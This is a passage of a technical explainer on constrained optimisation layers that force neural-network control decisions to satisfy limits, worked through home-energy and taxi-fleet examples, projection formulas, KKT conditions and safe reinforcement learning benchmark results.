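# Guaranteeing feasible decisions from neural policies with a constrained optimisation layer

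## What is a feasible decision, and what does a constrained optimisation layer do?

A constrained optimisation layer is a solver that sits between a neural network and whatever carries out the network's decisions. The network takes in a description of the current situation and outputs numbers, which the solver turns into a decision that satisfies a written list of conditions. Engineers add the solver because even a trained network that performs well on average can output a charging rate that trips a circuit breaker, or send one taxi to two customers at once. Control engineers call this arrangement a safety layer or a safety filter. In operations research, the study of how to plan and allocate resources, *Combinatorial Optimization Augmented Machine Learning* (Schiffer, Hoppe and colleagues, 2026) surveys a large family of such systems under the name in its title.

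### Decisions, constraints and solvers

A policy is a rule that maps an observation to a decision; here it always contains a neural network. A constraint is a condition the decision must satisfy, written as an equation, an inequality or a requirement that some quantity be a whole number. The feasible set contains every decision that satisfies all the constraints in the current situation, so it changes with the situation. An objective function assigns each decision a value, such as its cost, and a solver is an algorithm that searches the feasible set for the decision with the best value.

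Ruddick (2026), in *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. At 20:00 a car needs 2 kWh of charge by midnight. The charger can deliver at most 1 kWh in any hour, and electricity costs €0.10 per kWh until 22:00 and €0.05 after that. The decision is how many kWh to deliver in each of the four hours, $x_1$ to $x_4$. The constraints are $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4=2$ and $0\le x_i\le 1$, and the objective is the total bill.

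Charging 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 kWh meets both constraints and costs €0.175. Waiting until 22:00 and then charging 1 kWh in each remaining hour also meets them and costs €0.10, the lowest cost of any feasible plan. The first plan therefore has an optimality gap (the amount by which a decision is worse than the best feasible one) of €0.075. Charging nothing would be cheaper, but it leaves the car without its 2 kWh and so lies outside the feasible set. A solver can guarantee that a decision is feasible even when the decision is mediocre. That guarantee covers only the constraints that were written down, so if they omit the rating of a fuse, a feasible plan can still blow the fuse.

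How hard a problem is to solve depends on the form of its objective and constraints. The charging plan above is a linear problem because its objective and constraints are all weighted sums of the variables. Its feasible set is a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. A convex quadratic problem also has linear constraints, but its objective has squared terms and curves upwards like a bowl. Squared distance from a given point is one such objective, so this class is a natural choice for correcting a network's output.

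Both classes are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two feasible decisions stays inside the feasible set and that the objective never curves downwards. A search therefore cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global minimum. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe place the boundary between easy and hard problems at convexity, rather than at linearity as in the older view. Solvers for convex problems can run in milliseconds and are reliable enough to embed in other systems, and they give the landing of Falcon 9 rockets as an example.

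In a mixed-integer problem, some of the variables must be whole numbers. Wu (2023) gives the example of the number of aircraft carriers in a navy, where a fractional answer is meaningless. The feasible set is not convex, because halfway between "send vehicle A" and "send vehicle B" is "send half of each", which is not allowed. Integer problems are NP-hard in general, which means that nobody expects an efficient algorithm for all of them, according to the course notes *Integer Programming*. Some families, such as matching vehicles with customers, are much easier.

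### A house and a fleet

Two examples will recur. The house comes from Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, who built four working copies of a home's electrical circuit. Each has a battery, solar panels, a set of heaters that imitate the household's consumption, and an imitation car charger that draws up to 7.4 kW. The grid connection allows 9.2 kW in either direction. Every 15 minutes a controller chooses two numbers, the power of the battery and the power of the charger, and the main constraint links them:

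$$-9.2 \;\le\; \text{household} + \text{car} - \text{solar} - \text{battery discharge} \;\le\; 9.2 \quad \text{(kW)}$$

Suppose that on a dark evening the household uses 4 kW and the controller asks for full-speed charging with the battery idle. The total is 11.4 kW, which is 2.2 kW above the limit. Slowing the charger to 5.2 kW, drawing 2.2 kW from the battery, or combining smaller amounts of both would restore feasibility. In the same data, the household's consumption peaks at 9,229 W, which is 29 W above the limit before any charging. Without sun, the battery must then discharge even if the charger is idle. If the battery has no charge left, the feasible set is empty.

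The fleet example comes from *Hybrid Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Mobility on Demand Systems* (Enders, Harrison and colleagues, 2022). An operator of driverless taxis receives a batch of trip requests at each time step and must immediately reject each one or assign it to a vehicle. A vehicle can hold at most two requests at a time and take on at most one new request per step. With $K$ vehicles and $R$ requests, each request has $K+1$ possible outcomes, so there are up to $(K+1)^R$ combined decisions. Three vehicles with room and two requests give 16 combined decisions, three of which are infeasible because they send the same vehicle to both customers. Twenty vehicles and 20 requests give about $3\times10^{26}$. A network can't feasibly have one output for each combined decision, so the operator needs another way to turn a network's output into an assignment.

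### How a network learns to decide

A neural network is a chain of functions, its layers, containing many adjustable numbers called weights. Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how bad the network's output is. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes. A training program moves all the weights a small step against the gradient,

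$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha \nabla L(w),$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\alpha$ for the size of the step, and repeats this many times. Backpropagation is the procedure that computes the gradient, working back from the loss through one layer after another.

Almost any function can be a layer in a neural network. *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization* (Chen, Donti and colleagues, 2021) gives two requirements: a forward procedure that computes outputs from inputs, and a backward procedure that computes gradients. A solver for a convex problem can meet both, so it can be called a layer even though it is an entire algorithm rather than a formula. Solvers for discrete problems meet the first requirement easily but need additional techniques to meet the second.

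If someone can supply examples of good decisions, the loss can simply measure the distance from them. For a battery or a taxi fleet, often nobody can. Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with trial and error. At each step the policy observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well that step went. Training aims to maximise the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

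$$g = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots, \qquad 0\le\gamma\le 1.$$

In the house, the state is the household load, the solar output, the charge levels of the battery and the car, the electricity price, the hour and the day of the week. The action is the pair of power settings. The reward is essentially minus the cost of electricity over the last 15 minutes.

That reward is a poor guide on its own, because filling the battery at noon can cost money then and save more in the evening. Many methods therefore train a second network, the critic, to estimate the return that follows a given action in a given state. Training then shifts the policy network, called the actor, towards actions with higher estimates. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, use this actor-critic scheme to study the effect of placing a solver between the actor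 and the environment. Training can treat the solver as part of the policy or as part of the environment, and they find that the choice affects learning.

### From observation to executed decision

With these pieces the architecture is a short sequence:

**observation → network → proposal or scores → solver → executed decision**

The solver takes the network's output and the list of constraints, with current measurements filled in. In the house, the household load goes directly into the grid constraint, so respecting the limit does not depend on what the network has learned about household loads. Ruddick and colleagues run their solver every five seconds, far more often than the 15-minute controller, so it can adjust the settings when a cloud cuts the solar output, before the next decision is due. The network decides whatever the constraints leave open, such as whether to save the battery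 for the evening.

The network can pass the solver one of two things. The first is a proposal, a raw decision that may or may not be feasible, which the solver corrects. The solver is usually a projection layer, which returns the feasible decision closest to the proposal and leaves an already feasible proposal unchanged. For the dark evening above, if the battery can spare the power and a kilowatt counts the same on either device, the closest feasible pair splits the excess evenly, so the charger slows to 6.3 kW and the battery supplies 1.1 kW. A designer can also choose a different map into the feasible set. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) describes the general pattern as an unconstrained network followed by a fixed map into the feasible set, and proposes a map that places every decision strictly inside the set instead of on its edge.

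In the second form, the network outputs scores that set the solver's objective. Feasibility does not apply to these scores because they are not yet a decision. A combinatorial layer uses them to choose the best-scoring member of a discrete feasible set. In the fleet, the network of Enders and colleagues gives each pairing of a vehicle with a request a score between 0 and 1. Among the sets of pairings that use each vehicle and each request at most once, the solver picks the one with the highest total score. If one vehicle has the top score for both customers, only one customer gets that vehicle.

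The scores need not be forecasts. Schiffer and colleagues describe the winning entry in a 2022 vehicle-routing competition, where vans left a depot in waves and each wave could serve some waiting customers and leave others for later. The network assigned a prize to each customer, and the solver chose the routes that maximised prizes minus driving costs. The actual problem had no prizes, but training could adjust them to make the solver serve some customers now and postpone others.

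Predict-then-optimise, an older practice, also feeds a network's output to a solver, but it trains the network only to forecast accurately. A forecast that is 5% too low then counts as no worse than one that is 5% too high. For a delivery company, the low forecast may be much worse, since it can mean sending a second truck for the overflow, while the high one may only leave some empty space. Training a combinatorial layer on the cost of the final decision accounts for this difference.

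In most applications, the two forms correspond to continuous and discrete decisions, but there are exceptions. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) projects proposals onto sets with whole-number constraints. In the house example, Ruddick and colleagues call their correction a quadratic program, but it includes a 0-or-1 variable to keep the battery from charging and discharging at the same time, so it is strictly a mixed-integer quadratic program.

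### Penalties and post-hoc correction

The cheapest alternative to a solver is a penalty. The training program adds to the loss a term proportional to the size of any violation,

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \times \text{violation},$$

and the network goes into use with nothing after it. This gives a soft constraint, one that training encourages but nothing enforces when the policy is used. A hard constraint holds for every decision executed.

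The weakness shows up in a variant of the car-charging example where only the last hour is cheap. The best feasible plan puts 1 kWh there and 1 kWh in an earlier hour, for €0.15. Putting both in the last hour costs €0.10 but exceeds the charger's limit by 1 kWh. If $\lambda$ is below €0.05 per excess kilowatt-hour, the plan that breaks the limit has the lowest loss. A larger $\lambda$ removes that incentive but can distort the rest of what the network learns, a trade-off that *SLP-ProbHard* (2026) lists among the drawbacks of penalties. No value of $\lambda$ guarantees feasible decisions in situations that the training data did not cover. Wang, Fang and Zhang (2026) point out in *DiffSlack* that networks in general can still violate constraints in use if they rely on penalties alone, particularly when conditions drift away from those in training.

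Post-hoc correction enforces the constraints by repairing decisions when the policy is used, but training does not account for the repair. Chen and colleagues give the example of clipping, which reduces any output above its limit to the limit. They warn that performance can suffer because the network was trained without this correction. The discrete counterpart is to train a scoring network on its own and solve an integer program on its scores only when the policy is used.

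A post-hoc correction and a layer used during training can perform the same operation. In *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026), the projection reduces to clipping a single signal, the heat pump's for comfort or the car's for readiness at departure. The clipping applies throughout training as well as in use, so the policy learns from the consequences of the corrected action. If the constraints and solver are the same, training with the correction doesn't change feasibility in use, but it can improve the quality of the decisions.

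Designers also combine the methods. Ruddick and colleagues put the same solver behind all four of their controllers, including an untrained rule that always charges the car at full speed. For the reinforcement learning controller, they also deducted a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the uncorrected action was expected to violate a constraint. The penalty steers the network towards actions that need no repair, while the solver enforces the limit on the grid connection.

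## Why do neural policies return infeasible decisions?

Training lowers a loss averaged over many situations. A policy with a low average loss still makes small errors in almost every situation and large ones occasionally, and even a small error can violate a constraint. How often this happens depends largely on the form of the constraints and how many apply at once.

### Small errors against exact conditions

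Equations are the hardest constraints for a network to meet. In the car-charging example, the four hourly amounts must add up to exactly 2 kWh. A network that outputs four separate numbers may give a total of 1.98 or 2.03 kWh, and training can shrink the error without ever removing it. The plans that add up to exactly 2 kWh have zero volume in the space of all plans, so an output with any random error has zero probability of being one of them. Engineers therefore accept a small tolerance, but the network's output can still fall outside it.

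In *T-SKM-Net*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an ordinary neural network on scheduling generators for a standard model grid with 118 nodes. At every node, generation minus demand must equal the power that leaves along the lines. The neural network's cost was within 0.0004% of the optimum on average, but its largest error in a balance equation was about 0.30, against a tolerance of 0.001, so a near-optimal cost is not evidence that a schedule is feasible.

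The best decision is often exactly at the limit of an inequality constraint, where any error in the wrong direction makes it infeasible. For example, the cheapest charging plan runs the charger at its 1 kWh limit in both cheap hours. If a network's predictions of that plan are too high as often as they are too low, they exceed the limit about half the time in each of those hours. A policy can target a lower value to leave a margin, but it then buys less of the cheap electricity.

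### Many constraints at once

Small failure rates compound when a decision must satisfy many limits. If a policy satisfies each of 100 limits 99% of the time, independently of the others, it satisfies all of them only $0.99^{100}\approx 37\%$ of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, which raises this figure, but a policy with a high average satisfaction rate can still violate at least one limit most of the time.

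In the vehicle-path test of Wang and colleagues, each path has 200 constraints, of which 120 prevent collisions and the rest govern curvature and the spacing of points. A network that imitated an expert planner scored above 99% on average measures of curvature and spacing, but across 20,000 test scenes only 36% of its paths avoided every obstacle. If failures were independent, a 99.2% success rate on each collision constraint would be enough to produce that result. Penalties during training raised the share of collision-free paths to 73%. A projection layer, trained with a cruder signal than the expert's paths, reached 94%.

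Rare failures also add up over time. The house controller makes 96 decisions a day, so a policy that breaks the grid limit once in 1,000 decisions breaks it about 35 times a year.

### Choices with no middle ground

Suppose two taxis are equally good for a customer, and taxi A is sent in half of the training examples and taxi B in the other half. A network that minimises squared error learns the average, 0.5 for each taxi. Rounding the two numbers separately can send both taxis or neither. Averaging can also make continuous decisions infeasible when the feasible set is not convex. For example, the average of steering left and steering right around an obstacle is steering straight into it.

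Reinforcement learning doesn't copy examples, but it still relies on gradients, which are a poor guide to abrupt changes. In *SafeOR-Gym*, a benchmark of industrial planning problems, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) point out that a small change in a production decision can trigger a different sequence of tasks and abruptly make the schedule infeasible. They think this helps explain why learning was slow or unstable on their hardest problems.

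### Situations outside the training data

A network trained only on summer data has no training examples of a dark evening with the oven on and the battery empty. It still outputs two power settings for that evening, but nothing in its weights guarantees that they stay within the grid limit. A test set from the same summer would not expose the problem.

Even in familiar situations, testing gives weak assurance about rare failures. A policy that fails on average once in 1,000 decisions has a 5% chance of passing all of 3,000 independent tests. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues for constrained training over fixed penalties, but concedes that with either approach, a constraint that holds on the training data may not hold on new data.

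### What a network can satisfy by construction

Designers can build some constraints into the last step of a network, so that its output satisfies them for every input, including unfamiliar ones. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so a 7.4 kW charger set to $7.4\,\sigma(z)$ kW never exceeds its rating. The softmax function, $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1.

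Softmax and sigmoid outputs can't guarantee feasible decisions when several constraints involve the same variables. Suppose a car needs 2 kWh over four hours and can take at most 1 kWh in each hour. Multiplying softmax shares by 2 kWh gives the car its full charge, but shares of 10%, 10%, 20% and 60% put 1.2 kWh into the last hour, which exceeds the limit. Four sigmoids would respect the hourly limits but wouldn't guarantee a total of 2 kWh. Similarly, sigmoids can keep a home's car charger and battery within their own ratings while the combined power of the household and car still exceeds the home's 9.2 kW limit.

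A portfolio test by Zhu and colleagues shows how large the resulting error can be. The network had to divide money among stocks, with at least half going to a chosen group of technology companies. Without a correction, its allocations added up to one, but the group's total fell short of the required 0.5 by 0.496 on average.

Constraints can also link decisions across time. In one problem in *SafeOR-Gym*, a policy schedules a plant that separates air into liquid nitrogen, oxygen and argon. The policy outputs weights that blend past production profiles, so each hour's production is always something the plant can achieve. All eight algorithms still incurred large penalties for overfull tanks and unmet demand. Demand went unmet only late in training, after the policies had learned to produce less to keep the tanks from overflowing.

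*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu et al., 2024) finds the same division in electricity grids. Bounding the action is straightforward, but keeping the next state safe is hard because voltages and line flows respond nonlinearly to the action.

For discrete choices, a mask sets the probability of every forbidden option to zero. Masks suit a network that builds a delivery route one stop at a time under a limit on the van's load, because the van can always return to the depot, so a permitted option always exists (*LMask*, 2025). Delivery windows remove this guarantee, because visiting a customer with a late window first may be permitted but can make it impossible to reach another customer in time. A mask that ruled out all such dead ends would have to look ahead through the rest of the route, and computing it exactly is NP-hard, according to *Towards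 Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (2026).

### What a penalty weight does

In reinforcement learning, the penalty comes off the reward $r_t$ at each step:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \lambda c_t,$$

where the weight $\lambda$ acts as a price on the violation $c_t$, such as the number of kilowatts above the house's grid limit. As in the charging example, even a perfectly trained policy will break the limit whenever the expected gain is worth the price.

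To see how often, suppose the controller sets the charger's power $x$ for the next 15 minutes on a dark evening with the battery idle, without knowing exactly what the household load $H$ will be. Each extra kilowatt puts 0.25 kWh into the car. If electricity is €0.05 per kWh cheaper now than later, that saves $s=$ €0.0125. The controller therefore maximises

$$s\,x - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; H + x - 9.2)\big].$$

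Raising $x$ slightly gains $s$ per kilowatt and costs $\lambda$ times the probability of being over the limit. The best setting, if it lies between off and full speed, is where the two are equal:

$$P(H + x > 9.2) = \frac{s}{\lambda}.$$

With the weight $\lambda$ at €0.125 per kilowatt, the best policy overloads the connection in 10% of such steps. Raising the weight tenfold reduces this to 1%, and raising it a hundredfold reduces it to 0.1%, but charging is slower each time and no finite weight brings the overloads to zero.

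In some problems, no fixed penalty weight on the constrained quantity gives the right compromise. Ramirez and colleagues minimise $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ under the condition $\sin x\le\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.5$ the solution is $x=\pi/6$. The penalised version minimises $\cos x + c\sin x$. For any $c$ below 1, its minimum is at $\pi/2$, which breaks the limit. For any $c$ above 1, the minimum is at 0, which is well within the limit but gives $\cos x$ its worst value. Penalising only the excess of $\sin x$ above 0.5 does recover $\pi/6$ once the weight passes about 1.73, but a designer rarely knows such a threshold in advance.

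Finding a good penalty weight usually means training repeatedly, and the weight may not work on the next problem. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a sweep of fixed weights on five simulated tasks. The largest weight that kept at least 75% of the unpenalised return was 1 on one task, 10 on two and 30 on the other two.

Lagrangian methods adjust the weight during training instead:

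$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C-d)\big),$$

where $C$ is the measured violation, $d$ the permitted amount and $\eta$ a step size. The weight rises while violations exceed the permitted amount and falls when they drop below it. Ramirez and colleagues compared the two approaches on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights landed within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of 20 step sizes did. They note that a finer search would probably have found a working weight.

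The adjustable weight can also overshoot and oscillate. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) addresses this with a technique from control engineering. A steadier weight helps training reach the permitted amount of violation but doesn't change what that amount refers to.

### A limit on the expected total

In reinforcement learning, the permitted amount usually comes from a constrained Markov decision process. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the standard definition: among all policies $\pi$, find the one with the highest expected return that also satisfies

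$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

This definition bounds a sum over time, averaged over many runs. Suppose each violation adds 1 to the sum, the budget $d$ is 25 and, for simplicity, later violations count as much as early ones. A policy can then break the limit 25 times in every run, or 250 times in one run out of ten, and still satisfy the definition, even though either policy would trip the breaker in the house.

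The training algorithm may not keep to the budget either. Achiam and colleagues proved that after each update of their method, in its idealised form,

$$J_C \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ limits the size of the update and $\epsilon$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, roughly how much its choice there changes the future cost. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the permitted excess is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. That is a worst case, and typical excesses may be far smaller, but it offers no protection for a single step.

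In theory, a budget of zero would rule out infeasible decisions. Violations cannot be negative, so an expected total of zero means that they have probability zero. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) explains why Lagrangian training struggles with this budget. Because the measured violation is never below zero, the penalty weight can rise but never fall. The policy may stay unsafe if the weight starts too low, or stay too conservative to do its task if the weight starts too high.

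### Violation rates in recent benchmarks

Ramanujam and colleagues ran eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, most of them Lagrangian or penalty methods, on nine kinds of operations problem. They gave each algorithm a violation budget of 25 and measured its mean cost over ten evaluation runs. Cost is the sum of the penalties for broken constraints and, in some problems, the amount by which the simulator had to repair an action. Costs can therefore be compared within a row of the table below, but not between rows.

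| Problem | Algorithms within budget | Range of mean costs |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory management | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Grid with batteries | 6 of 8 | 0.02–120,440 |
| Switching generators on and off | 5 of 8 | 0–153 |
| Compressor maintenance | 1 of 8 | 20–11,676 |
| Blending of materials | 0 of 8 | 180–33,597 |
| Batch production (two versions) | 0 of 8 | 71–84 |
| Air separation | 0 of 8 | 11,748–28,864 |

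A conventional solver can find optimal schedules for these problems that satisfy every constraint, so feasible decisions did exist. Algorithms could stay within budget and still violate constraints. On the generator problem, three of the five algorithms within budget had costs between 5 and 10.

Wagner and colleagues set the violation budget to zero on seven simulated robot tasks, such as reaching a goal without touching hazards or moving without breaking a speed limit. They trained each method five times for 20 million steps and measured the share of episodes with no violations. Depending on the task, that share was 45% to 86% for PPO-Lagrangian and 33% to 89% for TRPO-Lagrangian. Constrained Policy Optimization reached 77% to 100%, but its reward was negative on five tasks. Their own method reached 66% to 100% with positive rewards on every task, but they still recommend pairing it with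 safeguards when the policy is in use.

Neither benchmark isolates the effect of enforcement, because the methods differ in many ways. *Learning When to Act* (2026) comes closer by applying the same one-step-ahead safety check either as a Lagrangian penalty or as a hard override, in policies that choose how long to wait before the next control update. There were no violations with the override, but with the penalty the violation rate on a simulated quadrotor was 35% for the best version saved during training and 59% for the final one. On a pendulum, the final rate with the penalty averaged 43% with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, which suggests that some training runs failed almost constantly and others hardly at all.

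### Where a soft constraint is enough

Su and colleagues note that grid operators may allow some voltage or line-capacity limits to be exceeded briefly, and that for storage and load scheduling a long-term average can matter more than any single moment. They also consider a driver's satisfaction with an electric car's charge an inherently soft constraint, since the aim is to get as close as possible to a target. Ramirez and colleagues likewise prefer penalties for quantities with no clear threshold, where a hard constraint would impose a stricter cutoff than the problem warrants.

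Soft constraints also take little compute. In the 118-node grid test, the plain network took 0.29 milliseconds per schedule, compared with about 4 to 6 with a constraint-enforcing step and 141 for a conventional solver. A penalty also still ranks infeasible options when no feasible one exists, such as when household demand alone exceeds the grid limit and the battery is empty.

A designer can therefore treat constraints in the same system differently. In the house, a penalty can handle the car's charging target, because a car that is 95% charged at departure is only a minor disappointment. An overloaded connection can cut off power to the whole house, so a low average rate of overloads is not enough.

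## How does a projection layer turn an infeasible output into a feasible one?

Each time the policy makes a decision, a projection layer solves a small optimisation problem to find the feasible decision closest to the network's proposal. If there is only one limit, a one-line formula gives the answer. Several limits are harder to handle because correcting for one can violate another.

### The nearest feasible decision

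Write $\hat u$ for the proposal and $u$ for the decision that the layer returns. With linear constraints, the layer solves

$$\min_{u}\ \tfrac12\|u-\hat u\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad Au=b,\quad Gu\le h.$$

Here $\|u-\hat u\|^2$ is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of $u$ and $\hat u$, and the factor ½ only simplifies the derivatives. Each row of $A$ and $b$ gives one equation, and each row of $G$ and $h$ gives one inequality. In the house example, the current load is part of $h$.

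The feasible set is convex, so there is exactly one nearest point unless the set is empty. To see why, suppose that two different feasible decisions $u$ and $v$ were both at the smallest possible distance $r$ from the proposal. The point $m$ halfway between them would also be feasible, and its distance would satisfy

$$\|m-\hat u\|^2 = r^2-\tfrac14\|u-v\|^2,$$

which is less than $r^2$. That contradicts the assumption that $r$ was the smallest distance.

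If the feasible set is not convex, a proposal can have several nearest feasible points. For example, a vehicle that must steer at least 10° left or 10° right to miss an obstacle has a feasible set in two pieces. Straight ahead is equally far from both, so a change of a hundredth of a degree in the proposal can switch the corrected decision from 10° left to 10° right. Projection onto a convex set avoids such jumps because it never moves two proposals further apart.

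### How to recognise the nearest point

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are a list of equations and inequalities that the nearest point satisfies and no other point does. They use one extra number per constraint, its multiplier, written $\nu_i$ for an equation and $\lambda_i$ for an inequality:

$$
\begin{aligned}
u-\hat u+A^\top\nu+G^\top\lambda&=0\\
Au=b,\quad Gu&\le h\\
\lambda&\ge 0\\
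\lambda_i\,(Gu-h)_i&=0\quad\text{for every } i
\end{aligned}
$$

These conditions can be read as a balance of forces, in which a spring pulls the decision towards the proposal and each inequality constraint acts as a wall. In the first line, the pull of the spring and the push of the walls cancel out, with $\lambda_i$ measuring how hard wall $i$ pushes. The second line keeps the decision inside the walls. The third means that a wall can push the decision back into the feasible set but can't pull it outwards, and the last means that a wall exerts no force unless the decision touches it. An equality constraint acts as a rail, which can push in either direction, so $\nu_i$ may have either sign.

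Chen and colleagues write these conditions out for their own projection layer because the same equations also yield the gradients for training.

### One limit

Suppose the only constraint is $g^\top u\le h$, an upper limit on a weighted sum. The first KKT condition becomes $u=\hat u-\lambda g$, so any correction moves the proposal $\hat u$ along $g$.

If the proposal already respects the limit, $\lambda=0$ and nothing moves. If it does not, $\lambda$ must be positive, and the last condition then places the decision exactly at the limit:

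$$g^\top(\hat u-\lambda g)=h \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{g^\top\hat u-h}{\|g\|^2}.$$

One formula covers both cases:

$$u=\hat u-\frac{\max(0,\;g^\top\hat u-h)}{\|g\|^2}\,g.$$

*PoSafeNet* (2026) derives this formula the same way and uses it in a safety layer that applies several such corrections in sequence.

In the house, suppose that the household draws 2 kW on a dark evening. The grid connection allows 9.2 kW, so the car charger and the battery may take 7.2 kW between them. Electricity is cheap, and the network proposes charging the car at 7.4 kW and the battery at 4.0 kW. Counting battery power as positive when the battery charges, the calculation runs as follows:

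1. The limit is $g=(1,1)$ and $h=7.2$, and the proposal is $\hat u=(7.4,\;4.0)$.
2. The proposed total is $7.4+4.0=11.4$ kW, which is 4.2 kW too much.
3. Since $\|g\|^2=1^2+1^2=2$, the multiplier is $\lambda=4.2/2=2.1$.
4. The corrected decision is $u=(7.4-2.1,\;4.0-2.1)=(5.3,\;1.9)$.

The two settings add up to 7.2 kW, and with the household's 2 kW the connection carries exactly 9.2 kW. To check that no feasible pair is closer, take any other pair at the limit, which must have the form $(5.3+d,\;1.9-d)$. Its squared distance from the proposal is

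$$(2.1-d)^2+(2.1+d)^2=8.82+2d^2,$$

which is smallest at $d=0$. Taking the whole 4.2 kW from the battery would double the squared distance, to 17.64.

The even split follows from the definition of distance, regardless of whether the car or the battery needs the electricity more. A designer can change that definition. If squared changes to the car's power count three times as much as those to the battery's, the car loses only 1.05 kW and the battery loses 3.15 kW, leaving 6.35 kW for the car and 0.85 kW for the battery.

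### Several limits

Now suppose that the battery is full and can't charge. The nearest feasible decision is 7.2 kW for the car and zero for the battery, which satisfies the KKT conditions with multipliers of 0.2 for the grid limit and 3.8 for the battery limit. Applying the formula to one limit after the other doesn't find this decision. The grid limit gives 5.3 kW for the car and 1.9 kW for the battery, and the battery limit then cuts the 1.9 kW to zero. The result is feasible, but the car charges at 5.3 kW when 7.2 kW is available.

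Correcting one limit at a time can also leave the output infeasible. Suppose the household draws 7 kW, which leaves 2.2 kW, and the battery is empty. If the policy proposes 7.4 kW for the car and 1.0 kW for the battery, the grid correction changes these to 4.3 and −2.1 kW. The empty battery can't supply 2.1 kW, so the second correction raises its setting to zero, which puts the total over the limit again, by 2.1 kW.

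The hard part is finding which limits the nearest point will touch. Once those are known, the KKT conditions become linear equations. With $m$ inequalities there are up to $2^m$ combinations, but a quadratic-programming solver finds the answer without trying them all. Interior-point solvers, for example, start with a relaxed version of the last KKT condition and tighten it step by step.

### Solvers inside networks, 2017 to 2019

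*OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) turned a quadratic program into a network layer. Commercial solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX handled one problem at a time, which is slow when training processes many examples together. Amos and Kolter therefore wrote an interior-point solver that handles a whole batch of small problems on a graphics processor, and measured it at more than 100 times the speed of the commercial solvers. Training could also adjust the layer's constraints. A network with this layer learned to solve 4×4 Sudoku from puzzles and their solutions, without being given the rules. The designer of a projection layer instead fixes the constraints in advance, because training should not be able to change a safety limit.

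*OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) applied the idea to an industrial robot arm with six joints. The network proposed a small change to each joint angle, and the layer returned the closest change that met 36 joint limits and 20 collision constraints. The set of positions that avoid an obstacle is not convex, so the collision constraints limited the arm's speed towards obstacles. Once part of the arm comes within a set distance of an obstacle, the permitted approach speed falls with the remaining gap and reaches zero at a safety margin. For a given arm position, this speed limit is a linear constraint on the joint movements.

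The layer added about 4 milliseconds to a 60-millisecond step. Over 7,000 simulated training episodes, the arm never collided while the layer was active. A network trained without the layer learned to reach the target but not to avoid obstacles, and on the real robot it knocked over a balloon in its path.

Early layers of this kind were hard to adapt to new problems. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019) connected them to CVXPY, a Python tool that lets users write a convex problem much as they would on paper. The software translates the problem into a solver's standard form, translates the solution back and supplies gradients to the neural-network libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow. Users could then implement projection onto most convex sets in a few lines of code, but each call still ran a general-purpose solver, and training can require millions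 of calls.

### HardNet: a formula for several limits

Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, replace the solver with a formula. It returns a feasible decision in one pass, though not always the nearest one. The constraints are linear, with a lower and an upper limit on each row:

$$\ell\le Gu\le h,$$

where $G$, $\ell$ and $h$ may all depend on the observation. Setting $\ell_i=h_i$ turns a row into an equation. The layer computes

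$$u=\hat u+G^{+}\big[\max(0,\;\ell-G\hat u)-\max(0,\;G\hat u-h)\big],\qquad G^{+}=G^\top(GG^\top)^{-1}.$$

The bracket lists how far each row must move to reach its limit, with a zero for every row already within its limits. The matrix $G^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $G$, converts those movements into a change in the decision. Because $GG^{+}$ is the identity matrix, this change moves every violated row exactly to its limit and leaves the value of every satisfied row unchanged.

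This works as long as the feasible set is not empty and $G$ has full row rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. $G$ therefore cannot have more rows than there are outputs.

In the house example, the layer's result differs from the nearest feasible point when the layer has two rows, the grid limit and the charger's range of 0 to 7.4 kW. Suppose the proposal is again 7.4 kW for the car and 4.0 kW for the battery. The charger is within its range, so the layer must leave its value unchanged and take the whole 4.2 kW excess from the battery. It returns 7.4 kW for the car and −0.2 kW for the battery, which means that the battery discharges slightly. This decision is 4.2 kW from the proposal, while the nearest feasible one is about 3.0 kW away. With the grid row alone, the formula reduces to the single-limit case and gives 5.3 and 1.9 kW, so adding a limit that the proposal already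 met changes the correction.

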